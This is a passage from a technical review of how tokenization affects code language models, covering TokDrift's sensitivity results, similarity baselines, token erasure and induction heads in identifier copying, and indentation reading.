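A flip can make a correct answer wrong or a wrong answer correct. If a rewrite causes 40 flips of each kind, accuracy stays the same, but all 80 flips count toward sensitivity.

### How often the answers change

Sensitivity averaged 9.26% for the naming rules and 8.29% for the spacing rules across the nine models. The table shows sensitivity by model size, in percent.

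| Model | Naming rules | Spacing rules |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, small | 11.48 | 10.22 |
| Llama 3, medium | 10.68 | 10.99 |
| Llama 3, large | 9.43 | 8.51 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, small | 7.73 | 7.07 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, medium | 7.95 | 8.87 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, large | 8.27 | 5.71 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, small | 9.88 | 8.36 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, medium | 8.95 | 8.71 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, large | 8.95 | 6.26 |

Large models were less sensitive to spacing than smaller ones. For naming, the differences between sizes were not statistically significant, and in the Qwen family the largest model was the most sensitive. Size may also matter for a reason unrelated to tokens, because larger models solve more of the problems and so probably have fewer borderline ones, where a change in spacing or naming most easily flips the result.

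Accuracy changed much less than sensitivity might suggest. Averaged over the models, single rules changed accuracy by between +0.32 and −2.90 percentage points, so most flips from correct to incorrect were offset by flips in the other direction. For example, if 8% of the affected samples flip and accuracy on the affected samples falls by half a point, then 4.25% became incorrect and 3.75% became correct.

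Some rules clearly lowered accuracy, mainly the two broad ones. When Li and colleagues put a space after every operator in Java, Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell from 43.15% to 34.88%. But putting a space after each full stop, which makes "factorial" a single token in `. factorial`, raised DeepSeek-Coder 33B's accuracy on Java from 57.36% to 59.43%.

### Similarity inside the model

To see where the difference arises, Li and colleagues looked inside Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the most accurate of the nine models. For every stretch of tokens that a rule changed, they calculated the cosine similarity at each layer between the vector at its last token in one version and the vector at its last token in the other. With Llama 3's splits of `sortedLst` and `sorted_lst`, for example, this method would compare the vector at "st" with the vector at "_lst".

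Similarity was almost zero at the input, rose and mostly levelled off in the middle layers, and fell again at the end. It stayed low in the middle layers as well for two spacing rules, one that turns `()` into `( )` and one that turns `).` into `) .`, separating a closing bracket from the dot of a method call.

Li and colleagues attribute this curve to the embeddings, arguing that a bad split produces a poor initial representation that later layers never fully correct. They recommend tokenizers whose splits follow the code's grammar. Alternatively, the early layers may repair most of the difference, as they do for many split English words, and most of the flips may have other causes.

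The low starting point doesn't favour either, because the comparison at the input is only between the embeddings of "st" and "_lst". Those can be nearly unrelated even if the later layers join the pieces well.

Li and colleagues also subtracted the original program's vector from the rewritten program's vector at a middle layer and plotted the differences with t-SNE, a method for showing high-dimensional data in two dimensions. Naming and spacing rewrites formed distinct groups, as did the individual rules within each kind. So the middle layers still hold information about which rewrite was applied to a program.

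A difference between the two vectors isn't necessarily damage, because `sortedLst` and `sorted_lst` are different names to a compiler, and a model that writes the wrong one produces a broken program. For naming rewrites, identical vectors would be a fault unless the model could recover the spelling from somewhere else. Ideally, the model would represent the meaning of both names in the same way and also keep a record of how the programmer wrote each one. A single cosine similarity can't show whether a model has done this or has only partly repaired the split name.

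### How similar are unrelated tokens?

Li and colleagues give no similarity figure for unrelated tokens, so the high similarity in the middle layers may not be evidence of repair. In many models, almost any two vectors from the middle layers point in similar directions. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) measured random pairs of vectors in five model families and reports an average similarity above 0.85 at mid-depth, with values of at least 0.99 in some layers of Qwen 3. In four of the families, similarity between random pairs rises quickly after the input, stays high for many layers and drops sharply in the last two, which is roughly the shape of the TokDrift curve.

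The baseline varies a lot between models, so one can't borrow it from another study. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) compared the last vectors of different prompts and found an average similarity of about 0.2 in a Llama and a Mistral model, but about 0.8 in a Pythia model. One simple correction measures how far a pair rises above the baseline, as a share of the distance that remains to 1:

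```
corrected similarity = (s_pair − s_random) / (1 − s_random)
```

Suppose the two versions of a name have a similarity of 0.9. If the baseline is 0.2, the corrected value is 0.88, which would suggest that the model had removed most of the difference, but if the baseline is 0.85, the corrected value is only 0.33.

Cosine similarity can also depend on very few of a vector's dimensions. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) examined four older models whose vectors have 768 dimensions. In one layer, a single dimension accounted for 88% of the average similarity between tokens. A high score in such a layer is weak evidence that two vectors are similar in the other 767 dimensions.

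Work on code has run into the same problem. *ProjAgent* (2026) tried to find code steps that do similar things by comparing a model's vectors after a projection meant to isolate reasoning, but the similarities were uniformly high, even for unrelated steps. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) uses a better method, which subtracts the average vector first and includes randomly mismatched solutions as a baseline. Solutions to the same problem in different programming languages were more alike than the mismatched ones, most clearly at intermediate to late depth. So models represent some of what a program does independently of its tokens, although this result concerns whole programs and not single names.

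The two spacing rules with low similarity are some evidence that the baseline similarity between vectors in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B is not extremely high everywhere, because if it were, these pairs would be similar too. But both rules compare punctuation with punctuation, such as "()" with " )", and punctuation may behave differently from names.

Low similarity does not reliably go with flipped answers either. Li and colleagues write that models are most sensitive to these two rules. But apart from the two broad rules, the three they single out as most disruptive are those that add a space inside empty brackets, after a full stop or before a semicolon. Only the empty-brackets rule is on both lists.

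### Would any small edit do the same?

A model writes a program one token at a time, and each token affects the next. Li and colleagues always took the most likely token, so the same input always gives the same output. But when two tokens near the beginning are almost equally likely, a tiny change in the input can change which one is chosen and lead to a different program. Li and colleagues report no flip rate for edits that leave the splits alone, such as adding a comment or replacing a variable name with a synonym that splits into the same number of pieces, so we don't know how much of the 8–9% is due to tokenization. Broken and repaired answers are nearly balanced, as one would expect if many of the flips came from near-ties between tokens.

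The nearest thing to a control is a comparison within the data. Li and colleagues sorted the affected samples by whether the rewrite moved any token boundary inside the code it touched, not counting boundaries the edit itself created. For example, when `sortedLst` becomes `sorted_lst`, the boundary between "L" and "st" disappears, so the sample counts as changed. The last column, calculated from their figures, gives the share of all flips that would disappear if the changed samples flipped only as often as the unchanged ones.

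| Rules | Model | Sensitivity, pieces unchanged | Sensitivity, pieces changed | Share of flips in excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming | Llama 3 70B | 8.13% | 11.21% | 14% |
| Naming | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 6.58% | 10.57% | 20% |
| Naming | DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 6.61% | 10.82% | 26% |
| Spacing | Llama 3 70B | 7.24% | 11.89% | 15% |
| Spacing | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 5.09% | 7.37% | 11% |
| Spacing | DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 5.80% | 7.12% | 7% |

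Sensitivity is higher in every row when the pieces change, which is the study's best evidence that splitting itself matters. But even if moved boundaries cause the entire difference, they account for at most about a quarter of the flips in these models. They may not cause all of it, because a longer program has more names, which makes it more likely both to contain a changed name and to go wrong for some other reason.

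Tokenization also affects the unchanged group, because a name can keep its boundaries and still be encoded as different vocabulary entries, as when "_len" becomes "Len". The comparison therefore tests only for harm from moved boundaries.

Naming rewrites split names much more often than they join them, yet accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points on average over the six naming rules. With the tokenizers of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5-Coder, token boundaries moved in 946 of the 2,238 samples changed by naming rules. The rewrite only added boundaries in 767 of those samples and only removed them in 105. The small change in accuracy makes large, lasting damage from splitting unlikely, although gains from some other part of the rewrites could in principle hide it.

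### Rare spellings and the meaning of capitals

Every rewrite also makes the code less typical. Li and colleagues used GitHub's search to count how often several spacing patterns occur in their original and rewritten forms. The table shows the rewritten form's frequency as a percentage of the original's, along with the change in accuracy averaged over the nine models.

| Rewrite | Language | Relative frequency | Change in accuracy (points) |
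|---|---|---|---|
| `).` to `) .` | Java | 0.06% | −0.16 |
| `()` to `( )` | Python | 0.09% | −0.72 |
| `()` to `( )` | Java | 0.14% | −1.09 |
| `);` to `) ;` | Java | 0.57% | −0.07 |
| `))` to `) )` | Java | 3.33% | −0.30 |
| space after a full stop | Java | 16.22% | −1.15 |
| space after a full stop | Python | 37.94% | −0.62 |

The two rules whose vectors stay dissimilar in the middle layers also produce the rarest spellings here. Their low similarity could therefore be due to the rarity of `( )` and `) .` rather than a failure to join anything, especially since neither rule changes a name.

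Rarity does not predict the loss of accuracy well, though. The rarest form barely lowers accuracy, while a space after a full stop is far more common but is among the changes that lower it most. Of the spacing rules, this one is the best candidate for a real effect of splitting, because it often changes the pieces of a method name. Its frequencies are probably too high, however. If the search included comments, it counted ordinary sentences, where a space follows nearly every full stop.

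*The Hidden Cost of Readability* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested the opposite change. It removed all optional indentation, spaces and line breaks from Java, C++ and C# programs, and optional spaces from Python, then had ten models fill in a missing section. The code took up about a quarter fewer input tokens, and on average the models' accuracy stayed nearly the same. DeepSeek-V3, for example, scored 79.1% with formatting and 80.0% without.

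Gemini 1.5 did much worse when Pan and colleagues removed only one kind of formatting, possibly because partly formatted code is less familiar than consistently compact code. Their averages don't rule out the kind of flips that TokDrift counts, and neither does their significance test, McNemar's, which checks only whether more answers flipped in one direction than the other.

Capitalization can also indicate what a name refers to. By convention, a name in SCREAMING_CASE is a constant and a name in PascalCase is usually a class. Rewriting a loop counter's name in SCREAMING_CASE doesn't change the program's behaviour, but it wrongly suggests that the counter is a constant. Models were less sensitive to the two rules that swap camelCase and snake_case, which are both ordinary styles for variables. In Python, the switch to SCREAMING_CASE lowered average accuracy by 0.85 points, while the switch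 to camelCase raised it by 0.29. All-capital names are also rarer, and tokenizers tend to split them into more pieces, so this comparison can't separate the effects of the misleading style, the rarity and the extra splitting.

### The same text with a different split

Changing only the tokens and leaving the text alone avoids most of these problems. A tokenizer always splits a given text the same way, but its vocabulary allows many other splits. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three instruction-tuned models on prompts split more finely at random, or with every character as a separate token. The table shows how much of their normal performance the models kept, averaged over 20 benchmarks.

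| Model | Random finer split | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The models had never trained on such splits, so this suggests that at least the stronger models repair them. But none of the 20 benchmarks tests code.

Zheng and colleagues ran a separate experiment on code with Llama 3.1 8B. The model read a snippet in one of six programming languages and chose the right description from four. Over 4,800 questions, accuracy rose from 68.6% with normal tokens to 82.9% when the input was split into single characters. If cutting names into meaningless fragments did lasting damage, we'd expect accuracy to fall. Zheng and colleagues suggest that single characters give the model better access to spelling. The longer input also gives the model more positions to compute at, which might help regardless of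 spelling. The experiment tested one model on one multiple-choice task, chosen because character-level input seemed likely to help. It shows that extreme splitting can be harmless or even useful, but doesn't show that it usually is.

In another of their experiments, Llama 3.1 8B correctly repeated about 92% of English words that it received as single characters. But when given a correctly spelled word split into characters and a real misspelling of that word in normal tokens, it identified the misspelling only 55.8% of the time, close to chance. The base model, before instruction tuning, did about as well at repeating words and no better at spotting misspellings. So the model can usually recover the word from its characters, but its internal state still differs enough from the normal one that it often confuses a correctly spelled word with a misspelled one.

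Models use the words they reassemble. Yang and colleagues gave models English questions split into single characters. They then subtracted the direction that represents each whole word in the model's output step from the vectors at that word's characters. Accuracy fell sharply when the subtraction began in an early layer, and much less when it began later. In Llama 3.2 3B, the early layers had recovered only about a quarter of the words, but removing those words still greatly reduced accuracy.

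Unusual splits do more harm in code generation. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, randomly re-split prompts from HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems, each with a function header and a description. OLMo 2 7B failed more often on re-split prompts than on normal ones, and failures increased with the share of tokens re-split. Of the four benchmarks they used, HumanEval showed the largest persistent gap between normal and re-split prompts. Random typos in the description did less harm than re-splitting the prompt, though we can't say how many typos are equivalent to a given amount of re-splitting. Among the model families they compared, Qwen 3 8B had the smallest gap, and the Gemma and Pythia models had much larger ones.

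Jain and colleagues also measured how far re-splitting moves the vector at the last token of the prompt:

```
displacement = vector with the new split − vector with the normal split
```

Over OLMo 2's training, the average displacement and its variance shrank in the early and middle layers but did not disappear, while the average grew at the final layer. Typos produced much the same pattern, so the model seems to have learned a general tolerance of small disturbances rather than something specific to split words.

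These raw distances are hard to interpret because they also shrink when the vectors get shorter. The final layer in the analysis is only a rescaled version of the one before it, so its different trend must come from the rescaling. The last token of the prompt reflects everything before it, most of which is English description, so the measurement can't show whether the model restored any particular identifier.

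In TokDrift, Li and colleagues used the tokenizer's normal splits but had to change the spelling, while Zheng and Jain, with their colleagues, kept the spelling but used splits that the models had never seen in training. Real code could avoid both problems, because some names, like `factorial`, are split after a full stop but not after a space. One could take many programs that contain both forms of a name and compare the vectors at the end of each form, using other names of the same kind as the baseline.

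### Separating what a name means from how it is split

Changing what names mean can affect a model far more than TokDrift's rewrites do. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) renamed variables, parameters and functions without changing the rest of each program. The anonymous version used placeholders such as `var0` and `func0`, and the confusing version used names from an unrelated program. The models then chose between a correct description of the code and a description of the program that supplied the confusing names. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

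| Model | Original names | Anonymous | Confusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.84 | 81.35 | 52.39 |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.63 | 98.63 | 73.27 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 98.98 | 98.63 | 78.66 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.98 | 98.98 | 76.11 |

The confusing names come from real programs in the same collection, so tokenizers presumably split them about as much, on average, as the original names. Their meaning is different, however, and accuracy falls by 20 to 40 points. Placeholders also change the tokens, and most take at least two because tokenizers usually separate letters from digits, yet they make almost no difference to three of the four models. Shen and colleagues did not count tokens, so the distinction between the effects of meaning and splitting is inferred from how they chose the names.

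The errors also reflect the meaning of the new names. One program began to calculate how far numbers lie from their average but used names such as `even_odd_count`, and GPT-3.5-turbo completed it with code that counts even and odd numbers. On this kind of completion task, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 86.22% of problems with the original names, 89.37% with placeholders and 57.48% with confusing names.

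The effect nearly disappears when the answer depends less on the names. Shen and colleagues asked three models for the types of 317 Python variables whose types were clear from the surrounding code. Replacing a variable's name with a placeholder or a misleading name changed accuracy by −3.2 to +2.2 points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. When the task was to summarize code, placeholders lowered every model's scores, as one would expect when the words in the names are useful evidence.

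TokDrift's naming rules keep the words in each name, so these large effects of meaning don't apply, except for anything a model infers from capitalization. The results with placeholders are more relevant because they limit how many answers could have changed. GPT-4o-mini got 1.02% of the choices wrong with the original names and the same share wrong with placeholders. Even if the two sets of mistakes didn't overlap, only about 2% of its answers changed, well below the 8–9% in TokDrift. However, choosing between two descriptions is much easier than writing a working program, so fewer answers are close enough for a change of tokens to flip them.

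## Can a model copy an identifier exactly after its pieces are merged?

A model can probably copy the identifier exactly in most cases, because merging does not remove the earlier pieces from the context. The vectors at "sorted" and "L" remain at their own positions, and some attention heads copy from earlier positions one token at a time. But no published experiment seems to have tested this on split identifiers.

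A model that remembers only a word's meaning can often use a synonym in prose, but in code it can't replace `sortedLst` with `sortedList`. If the vector at "st" came to represent "a sorted list" but lost the spelling, the model could still use it to explain the program but would have trouble using it to continue the code.

### What probes can no longer read

There is evidence that something like this loss happens in English words. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on Llama 2-7B and Llama 3 8B. Each probe took the vector from one position at one layer and predicted the current token, one of the three before it, or the next one. The training text was 428,000 tokens sampled from the Pile, a large public collection of prose and code.

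Feucht and colleagues then tested the probes on 500 Wikipedia articles. Llama 2's tokenizer splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", so at "astern" the probe for the preceding token should output "he". The probes' accuracy dropped sharply within the first layers at the last pieces of split words, but not at other tokens. It dropped for the preceding tokens and even for the last piece itself. The same happened with multi-word names. At "Wars" in "Star Wars", accuracy fell for both "Star" and "Wars". The researchers call this token erasure.

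The drop was much weaker at the first and middle tokens of the names, which suggests that the probes didn't fail at the last token just because they had seen too few such words in training. Erasure also happens at roughly the depth where Kaplan and colleagues could best read whole words from the last piece, which fits the idea that the model overwrites the pieces as it builds the word.

### Finding the model's own vocabulary

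If erasure marks the end of a joined unit, one could use it to find out which sequences a model joins. Feucht and colleagues built a score for this. For a sequence of n tokens from position p to position q, it compares the probes at layer 1 with those at layer 9:

```
δ(t, i) = P(token t+i, read at layer 1) − P(token t+i, read at layer 9)

ψ = [ δ(q, 0) + Σ ± δ(t, i) ] / (1 + 2n)
```

P is the probability that the probe at position t assigns to the correct token. The sum covers every position in the sequence and the two tokens before each one (i = −1 and −2). A drop in P counts as positive if the forgotten token lies inside the sequence and as negative if it lies before the start. The first term raises the score when the last token "forgets" itself.

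As an invented example, suppose the probabilities of "st", "L" and "sorted" all fall from 0.9 to 0.2 at "st", the probability of "sorted" falls from 0.9 to 0.6 at "L", and nothing else changes. The whole name then scores (0.7 + 0.7 + 0.7 + 0.3) / 7, or 0.34. The fragment "L" plus "st" scores only (0.7 + 0.7 − 0.7 − 0.3) / 5, or 0.08, because "sorted" is outside the fragment and its drops are subtracted. An algorithm that cuts a document into its highest-scoring segments would therefore keep the name together.

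The method finds few split words. On the Wikipedia articles, it returned about 1,800 sequences for Llama 2, of which 44.9% were split words or named entities. This precision was about 30% on Pile documents, and for Llama 3 it was only 5% on Wikipedia and 3% on the Pile. The other sequences are not all mistakes, since nobody has a list of the units that a model really uses. Recall, the share of all split words that the method found, was below 2% for Llama 2 and about 0.1% for Llama 3, presumably in part because the final lists include only sequences that occurred at least twice.

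Several of Llama 3's highest-scoring sequences in the Pile come from code.

| Sequence | Occurrences | Score |
|---|---|---|
| a semicolon, a line break and `internal static` | 9 | 0.54 |
| the end of a comment, then `private $` | 2 | 0.51 |
| `');`, a line break and `INSERT INTO` | 10 | 0.50 |
| `at org.apache.c` | 2 | 0.47 |

These examples suggest that Llama 3 may handle common runs of keywords somewhat like stock phrases. `internal static` is a pair of modifiers in C#, and `INSERT INTO` begins a command in the database language SQL. But the units do not follow the grammar. Two start with the end of the previous statement, and the last stops in the middle of a name. The counts also don't measure how many different files the sequences came from, so ten copies of `INSERT INTO` could all be from one database dump.

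None of the four is a complete name that a programmer invented. The closest items are in Llama 2's results, where "ENOENT", a standard error code for a missing file, scored 0.55 together with its opening quotation mark. In a question about JavaScript, the top-scoring sequence was "submodel". Both names could have appeared many times in training, and Feucht and colleagues tested only named subjects that the models had learned. It is unknown whether erasure occurs at the end of a name like `mergedInvoiceLst`. It might not if the model has no stored unit to replace the pieces.

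### A failed probe does not mean lost information

A linear probe finds information only if a weighted sum can recover it. The probe would fail if the model moved the spelling to another part of the vector or stored it in a form that depends on the word, even though the information was still there.

There is even a proof that some trace always remains. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, showed that two different prompts almost surely produce different vectors at the last token. The argument runs as follows:

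1. Take any two prompts and measure the squared distance between their final vectors. This distance is a very smooth (real-analytic) function of the model's weights.
2. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume.
3. One can construct weights that separate the two prompts, which rules out zero everywhere.
4. Training starts from random weights, and gradient steps have zero probability of landing in that set.

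A prompt that ends in `row_col` and one that ends in `col_row` produce different vectors. Nikolaou and colleagues made billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts with the same vector.

The proof rules out complete erasure, but it does not show that the model can still spell the name from the vector at its last piece. The difference between two vectors can be too small or too scrambled for any later layer to use. Nikolaou and colleagues also give an algorithm that recovers a prompt exactly, but it needs the vectors at every position. Efficient recovery from the last vector alone remains unsolved.

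### Copying one token at a time

The model may not have to, because it can look the name up where it first occurred. The best-known mechanism for this is the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues described in 2021. If a text contains A followed by B, and A comes up again, an induction head makes B more likely. It works together with a second head in an earlier layer:

1. The earlier head copies information about each token to the position after it, so the vector at "L" also records that "sorted" came before.
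2. When "sorted" occurs again, the induction head looks for a position whose recorded predecessor is "sorted". It finds "L".
3. It copies the "L" to the current position, which raises the probability of "L" as the next token.

This procedure does not depend on what the tokens mean. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024) identified induction heads by repeating sequences of 50 random tokens and measuring how much attention each head paid to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token. About 3% of the heads in Llama 3 8B scored 0.3 or higher, and some reached 0.98.

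These heads matter for more than plain repetition. In one task, the model saw ten labelled examples and had to decide whether a string of letters repeated a pair, as in "X H X H". Its accuracy was 91.3%, where chance is 50%. Disabling the 1% of heads with the highest scores lowered accuracy to 59.7%, while disabling the same number of random heads lowered it only to 85.9%. Crosbie and Shutova also left the heads running but blocked their attention to tokens that had followed earlier tokens similar to the current one. Accuracy then fell to 65.3%, so most of the drop comes from losing this attention pattern.

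### A second route for whole words

Ordinary induction heads, or token heads, copy the next token. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found a second kind, the concept induction head (or concept head), which copies a whole word or name.

To tell them apart, Feucht and colleagues built prompts in which a sequence of random tokens followed by a split word, such as "waxwing" ("w", "ax", "wing"), appears twice. They took the output of a single head just before the word's second occurrence and patched it into a run on a prompt with a different first half. If the patch made "ax" more likely one step later, the head had carried information about more than the next token, "w". The largest effects were at least three times smaller when the target was the second of two random tokens, so these heads don't just copy lists of tokens.

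The two kinds of head also attend to different places. When Llama 2 is about to repeat "windowpane", which its tokenizer splits into "window", "p" and "ane", token heads attend to "window" and concept heads attend to the last piece, "ane", where the joined representation should be.

Next, Feucht and colleagues disabled each kind of head while the model repeated or transformed lists of ten items. The results for Llama 2-7B were:

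| Task | Without token heads | Without concept heads |
|---|---|---|
| Copying random tokens | fails | little change |
| Copying English words | little change | little change |
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | little change | large drop |

Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B gave similar results, although removing concept heads from OLMo 2 also made it worse at copying random tokens. In Pythia 6.9B the two routes were harder to separate.

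The second row suggests that either route is enough for a real word, but it is limited evidence that a model can copy an identifier exactly, because Feucht and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its first token was right. A model that began `sortedLst` with "sorted" and continued with "List" would have passed.

The concept route would also be prone to this error, because it seems to carry meaning without spelling. When Feucht and colleagues patched the output of concept heads from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt into a Japanese-to-Chinese one, the model wrote the word from the first prompt in Chinese. A head that passes on "child" in a form that works for any language may well pass on `sortedLst` in a form that fits `sortedList` and `sorted_lst` just as well.

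Their one test on code supports the same conclusion. Models were asked to copy a short Python loop that collects every second element of `bar` in a list called `foo`. With 32 token heads disabled, Llama 3 8B kept the program's meaning but not its exact text, writing an equivalent list comprehension instead. The other three models no longer wrote equivalent code. The test used only one snippet, and names as common as `foo` and `bar` are probably single tokens, so it doesn't show how models copy split identifiers. Repeating it with names like `sortedLst` would be easy, and would show whether the model starts to misspell them in ways that preserve their meaning.

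### The difficulty with the last piece

The token route also depends on the vector at the last piece. To copy "st", a token head reads the vector where "st" first appeared, but in known words, probes can no longer identify the current token from the vector at the last piece. Many of the strongest token heads are in later layers, after most of the erasure.

One possible answer is that the token heads can read what the probes cannot. In a follow-up, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, added up the matrices with which the 80 strongest token heads of Llama 2-7B transform what they read:

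```
token lens = Σ O_h V_h     (over the 80 heads h)
```

They applied this lens to the vector at each word's last token, then added and subtracted the results. For example, "coding" minus "code" plus "dance" should land nearest to "dancing". For most changes of written form, the arithmetic worked better with the lens than with the untransformed vectors. The equivalent lens for concept heads worked better for meanings, such as matching capitals to countries. Information about a word's written form is therefore still available at its last token, where token heads can pick it up. However, they don't report results for split words separately, and a vector could encode that a word ends in "-ing" without encoding all its pieces.

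The concept route could also supply the last piece of a familiar word, since a model that represents the whole word "windowpane" can predict how it ends. This would not help with an arbitrary abbreviation. New names may not undergo erasure, which could make them easier for token heads to copy than familiar ones.

### Copying heads and code

Programs constantly repeat names and syntax, so induction heads have many patterns to copy in code. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) found an induction head that appears partly specialised to code. Their model had only two layers and no MLPs, with two induction heads in the second layer.

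Wang and colleagues compared the two heads by how precisely their weights need to be set. Roughly, they made small random changes to each head's weights and checked how much worse the model's predictions became. The two heads scored almost the same on the mixed training text, but one scored clearly higher on code from GitHub. When they disabled that head, the model's predictions worsened most on repeated sequences with punctuation and special characters. That head also developed several thousand training steps later than the other.

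This suggests more specialisation in repeated syntax than in names. The model has no MLPs, so it can't join pieces in the way that Busigin and Pinter describe for Llama 2, and its results are evidence only about token copying.

### Copying `sortedLst`: an illustration

Consider two lines of Python in which the name is defined and then used:

```
sortedLst = sorted(nums)
sortedLst.pop()
```

Llama 3's tokenizer splits the name the same way in both lines. The table shows what each route would contribute as the model writes the second line. These contributions follow from the descriptions above, and nobody has measured them.

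| Next token | Token heads | Concept heads |
|---|---|---|
| "sorted" | little help, since the line break before the name has no earlier match | read the first "st" and favour a name meaning "sorted list" |
| "L" | find the earlier "sorted" and copy "L" | favour any spelling of "list", including "List" |
| "st" | find the earlier "L" and copy "st" | may favour "ist", which would complete "List" |
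| ".pop" | find the earlier "st" and copy " =" | contribute little, as the name is complete |

The concept heads would help select the variable, and the token heads would get its spelling right. In the last row, however, the token heads get in the way because they predict only what followed "st" last time, so the rest of the model has to outweigh that prediction.

The token route also becomes less certain if the program has a second variable, `sortedIdx`, because "sorted" then has two possible next tokens. As with `sortedLst` and `mergedLst`, a joined representation could indicate which name is meant, and here it would make exact copying easier. Models do have some ways to handle such cases, which *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) links to induction heads that adapt their attention to the context, for instance after "San" in a text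 that mentions several cities.

If the second line is instead `print(sortedLst)`, the first token may be "(sorted", which has not occurred before, so the token heads can't copy it directly.

### Where exact copying fails

Errors in longer copying tasks occur in similar places. In *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025), models copying passages of scrambled Latin made most of their errors at tokens that were followed by different tokens at different points in the passage. The same models copied passages from recent scientific papers perfectly.

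Newer models still struggle to copy repetitive text exactly. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro strings in which short blocks repeat many times. The more repetitive the string, the less often the models copied it correctly, and on longer inputs accuracy often fell well below 50%. Wen and colleagues think that the models find their place by matching the local context, much as induction heads do, and lose it when many places look alike. *Copying Under Repetition* (2026) likewise found that leading models copy random strings accurately but fail on repetitive ones. An identifier is far shorter than these strings, so a single name should rarely cause trouble. A file full of near-identical names, such as `row_col_1`, `row_col_2` and `col_row_1`, is more like the repetitive strings in these tests.

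In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested copying on real code and on random strings that resemble security keys. On the code task, smaller open models had to explain a Python snippet and then reproduce it exactly. In some errors, the model replaced a token in the middle with a plausible alternative, as "List" would be for "Lst". In others, it continued past where it should have stopped, like the " =" in the illustration. Most correct tokens scored well above the next most likely token, while errors clustered where the two were nearly tied.

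Small error rates add up over a long program. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) points out that training minimises the average error per token and never requires a long output to be perfect. If a model copied each piece correctly 99.9% of the time, and errors were independent, it would write a three-piece name 100 times without a mistake in about 74% of programs (0.999³⁰⁰).

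Another approach is to build copying into the model. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, added a component that can point to an earlier position and output the token there. It takes the token from the input text, so erasure at that position can't corrupt the spelling, though the component can still point to the wrong place. After fine-tuning, their 1.7-billion-parameter model with ordinary attention improved slightly on two Python benchmarks, from 20.4% to 21.1% on HumanEval and from 16.9% to 17.5% on MBPP. In a version whose attention reaches back only 256 tokens, the gains were about four to five points. The modified models also relied on fewer induction heads, which suggests that the new component performs some of their function.

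## What can later layers read about indentation and line layout?

Models can compute layout features that no single token contains. Experiments have found that the early or middle layers of several models encode position within a line, and that some small models encode the depth of nested brackets. Both features are similar to indentation but not the same, so most claims about how models read indentation are still inferences.

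### What the tokens supply

How much processing an indent requires should depend on the tokenizer. This prediction is based on reasoning about the tokens alone, not on measurements.

If the tokenizer encodes each indent as a single token, with a different token for each common width, that token's embedding identifies the width, and a probe could read it before the first layer. An attention head would still have to carry the width to the words on the line.

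If every space is a token, as in GPT-2, the spaces all have the same embedding and the model has to count them. Attention is badly suited to counting because its weights add up to one, so the average of seven identical vectors is the same as the average of three. A head can get around this by including the line break. If it spreads its attention evenly over the line break and the n space tokens that follow, the line break receives

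```
share = 1 / (n + 1)
```

An indent of four spaces produces three separate space tokens, because the fourth space is part of the next word's token, so the share is 1/4. For indents of eight and twelve spaces, it is 1/8 and 1/12. Each width has a different share, but the differences shrink as the indentation gets deeper. Information about token positions offers another way to count the spaces.

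The Llama 3 and GPT-4o tokenizers usually split an indent's width across two tokens. A four-space indent before `print`, for example, becomes a three-space token followed by "&nbsp;print". The first token is almost enough to determine the width, because a model can learn that a three-space token means a four-space indent. This inference fails when a prompt ends right after the indentation, because all four spaces then form a single token, which in finished code normally means a five-space indent.

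Width is also not the same as depth. Eight spaces mean the second level in a file that indents by four and the fourth level in a file that indents by two. Python has no closing brace, so the end of a block shows only in a smaller indent on a later line, and the model has to compare the two lines. Inside brackets, Python ignores indentation altogether:

```
total = add(first,
            second)
```

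The second line starts with twelve spaces but opens no block. To interpret an indent correctly, a model therefore needs the indent's width, the widths of earlier indents and the number of brackets still open.

A direct test would train the same indentation probe on models whose tokenizers treat whitespace differently. None of the experiments described below did that.

### How a model counts characters in a line

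The most detailed account of how a model works out layout is about line breaks in English prose. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku on text wrapped at fixed widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku reliably predicted the line breaks.

Nothing in the input states how long a token is or where the limit lies. In one example, the text wraps at 50 characters, the current line has reached 42, and the next word needs ten more, counting its space and full stop. To predict a line break there, the model has to

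1. add up the lengths of the tokens on the current line;
2. work out the limit from earlier lines;
3. compare the two to find how much room is left;
4. check whether the word it is about to write will fit.

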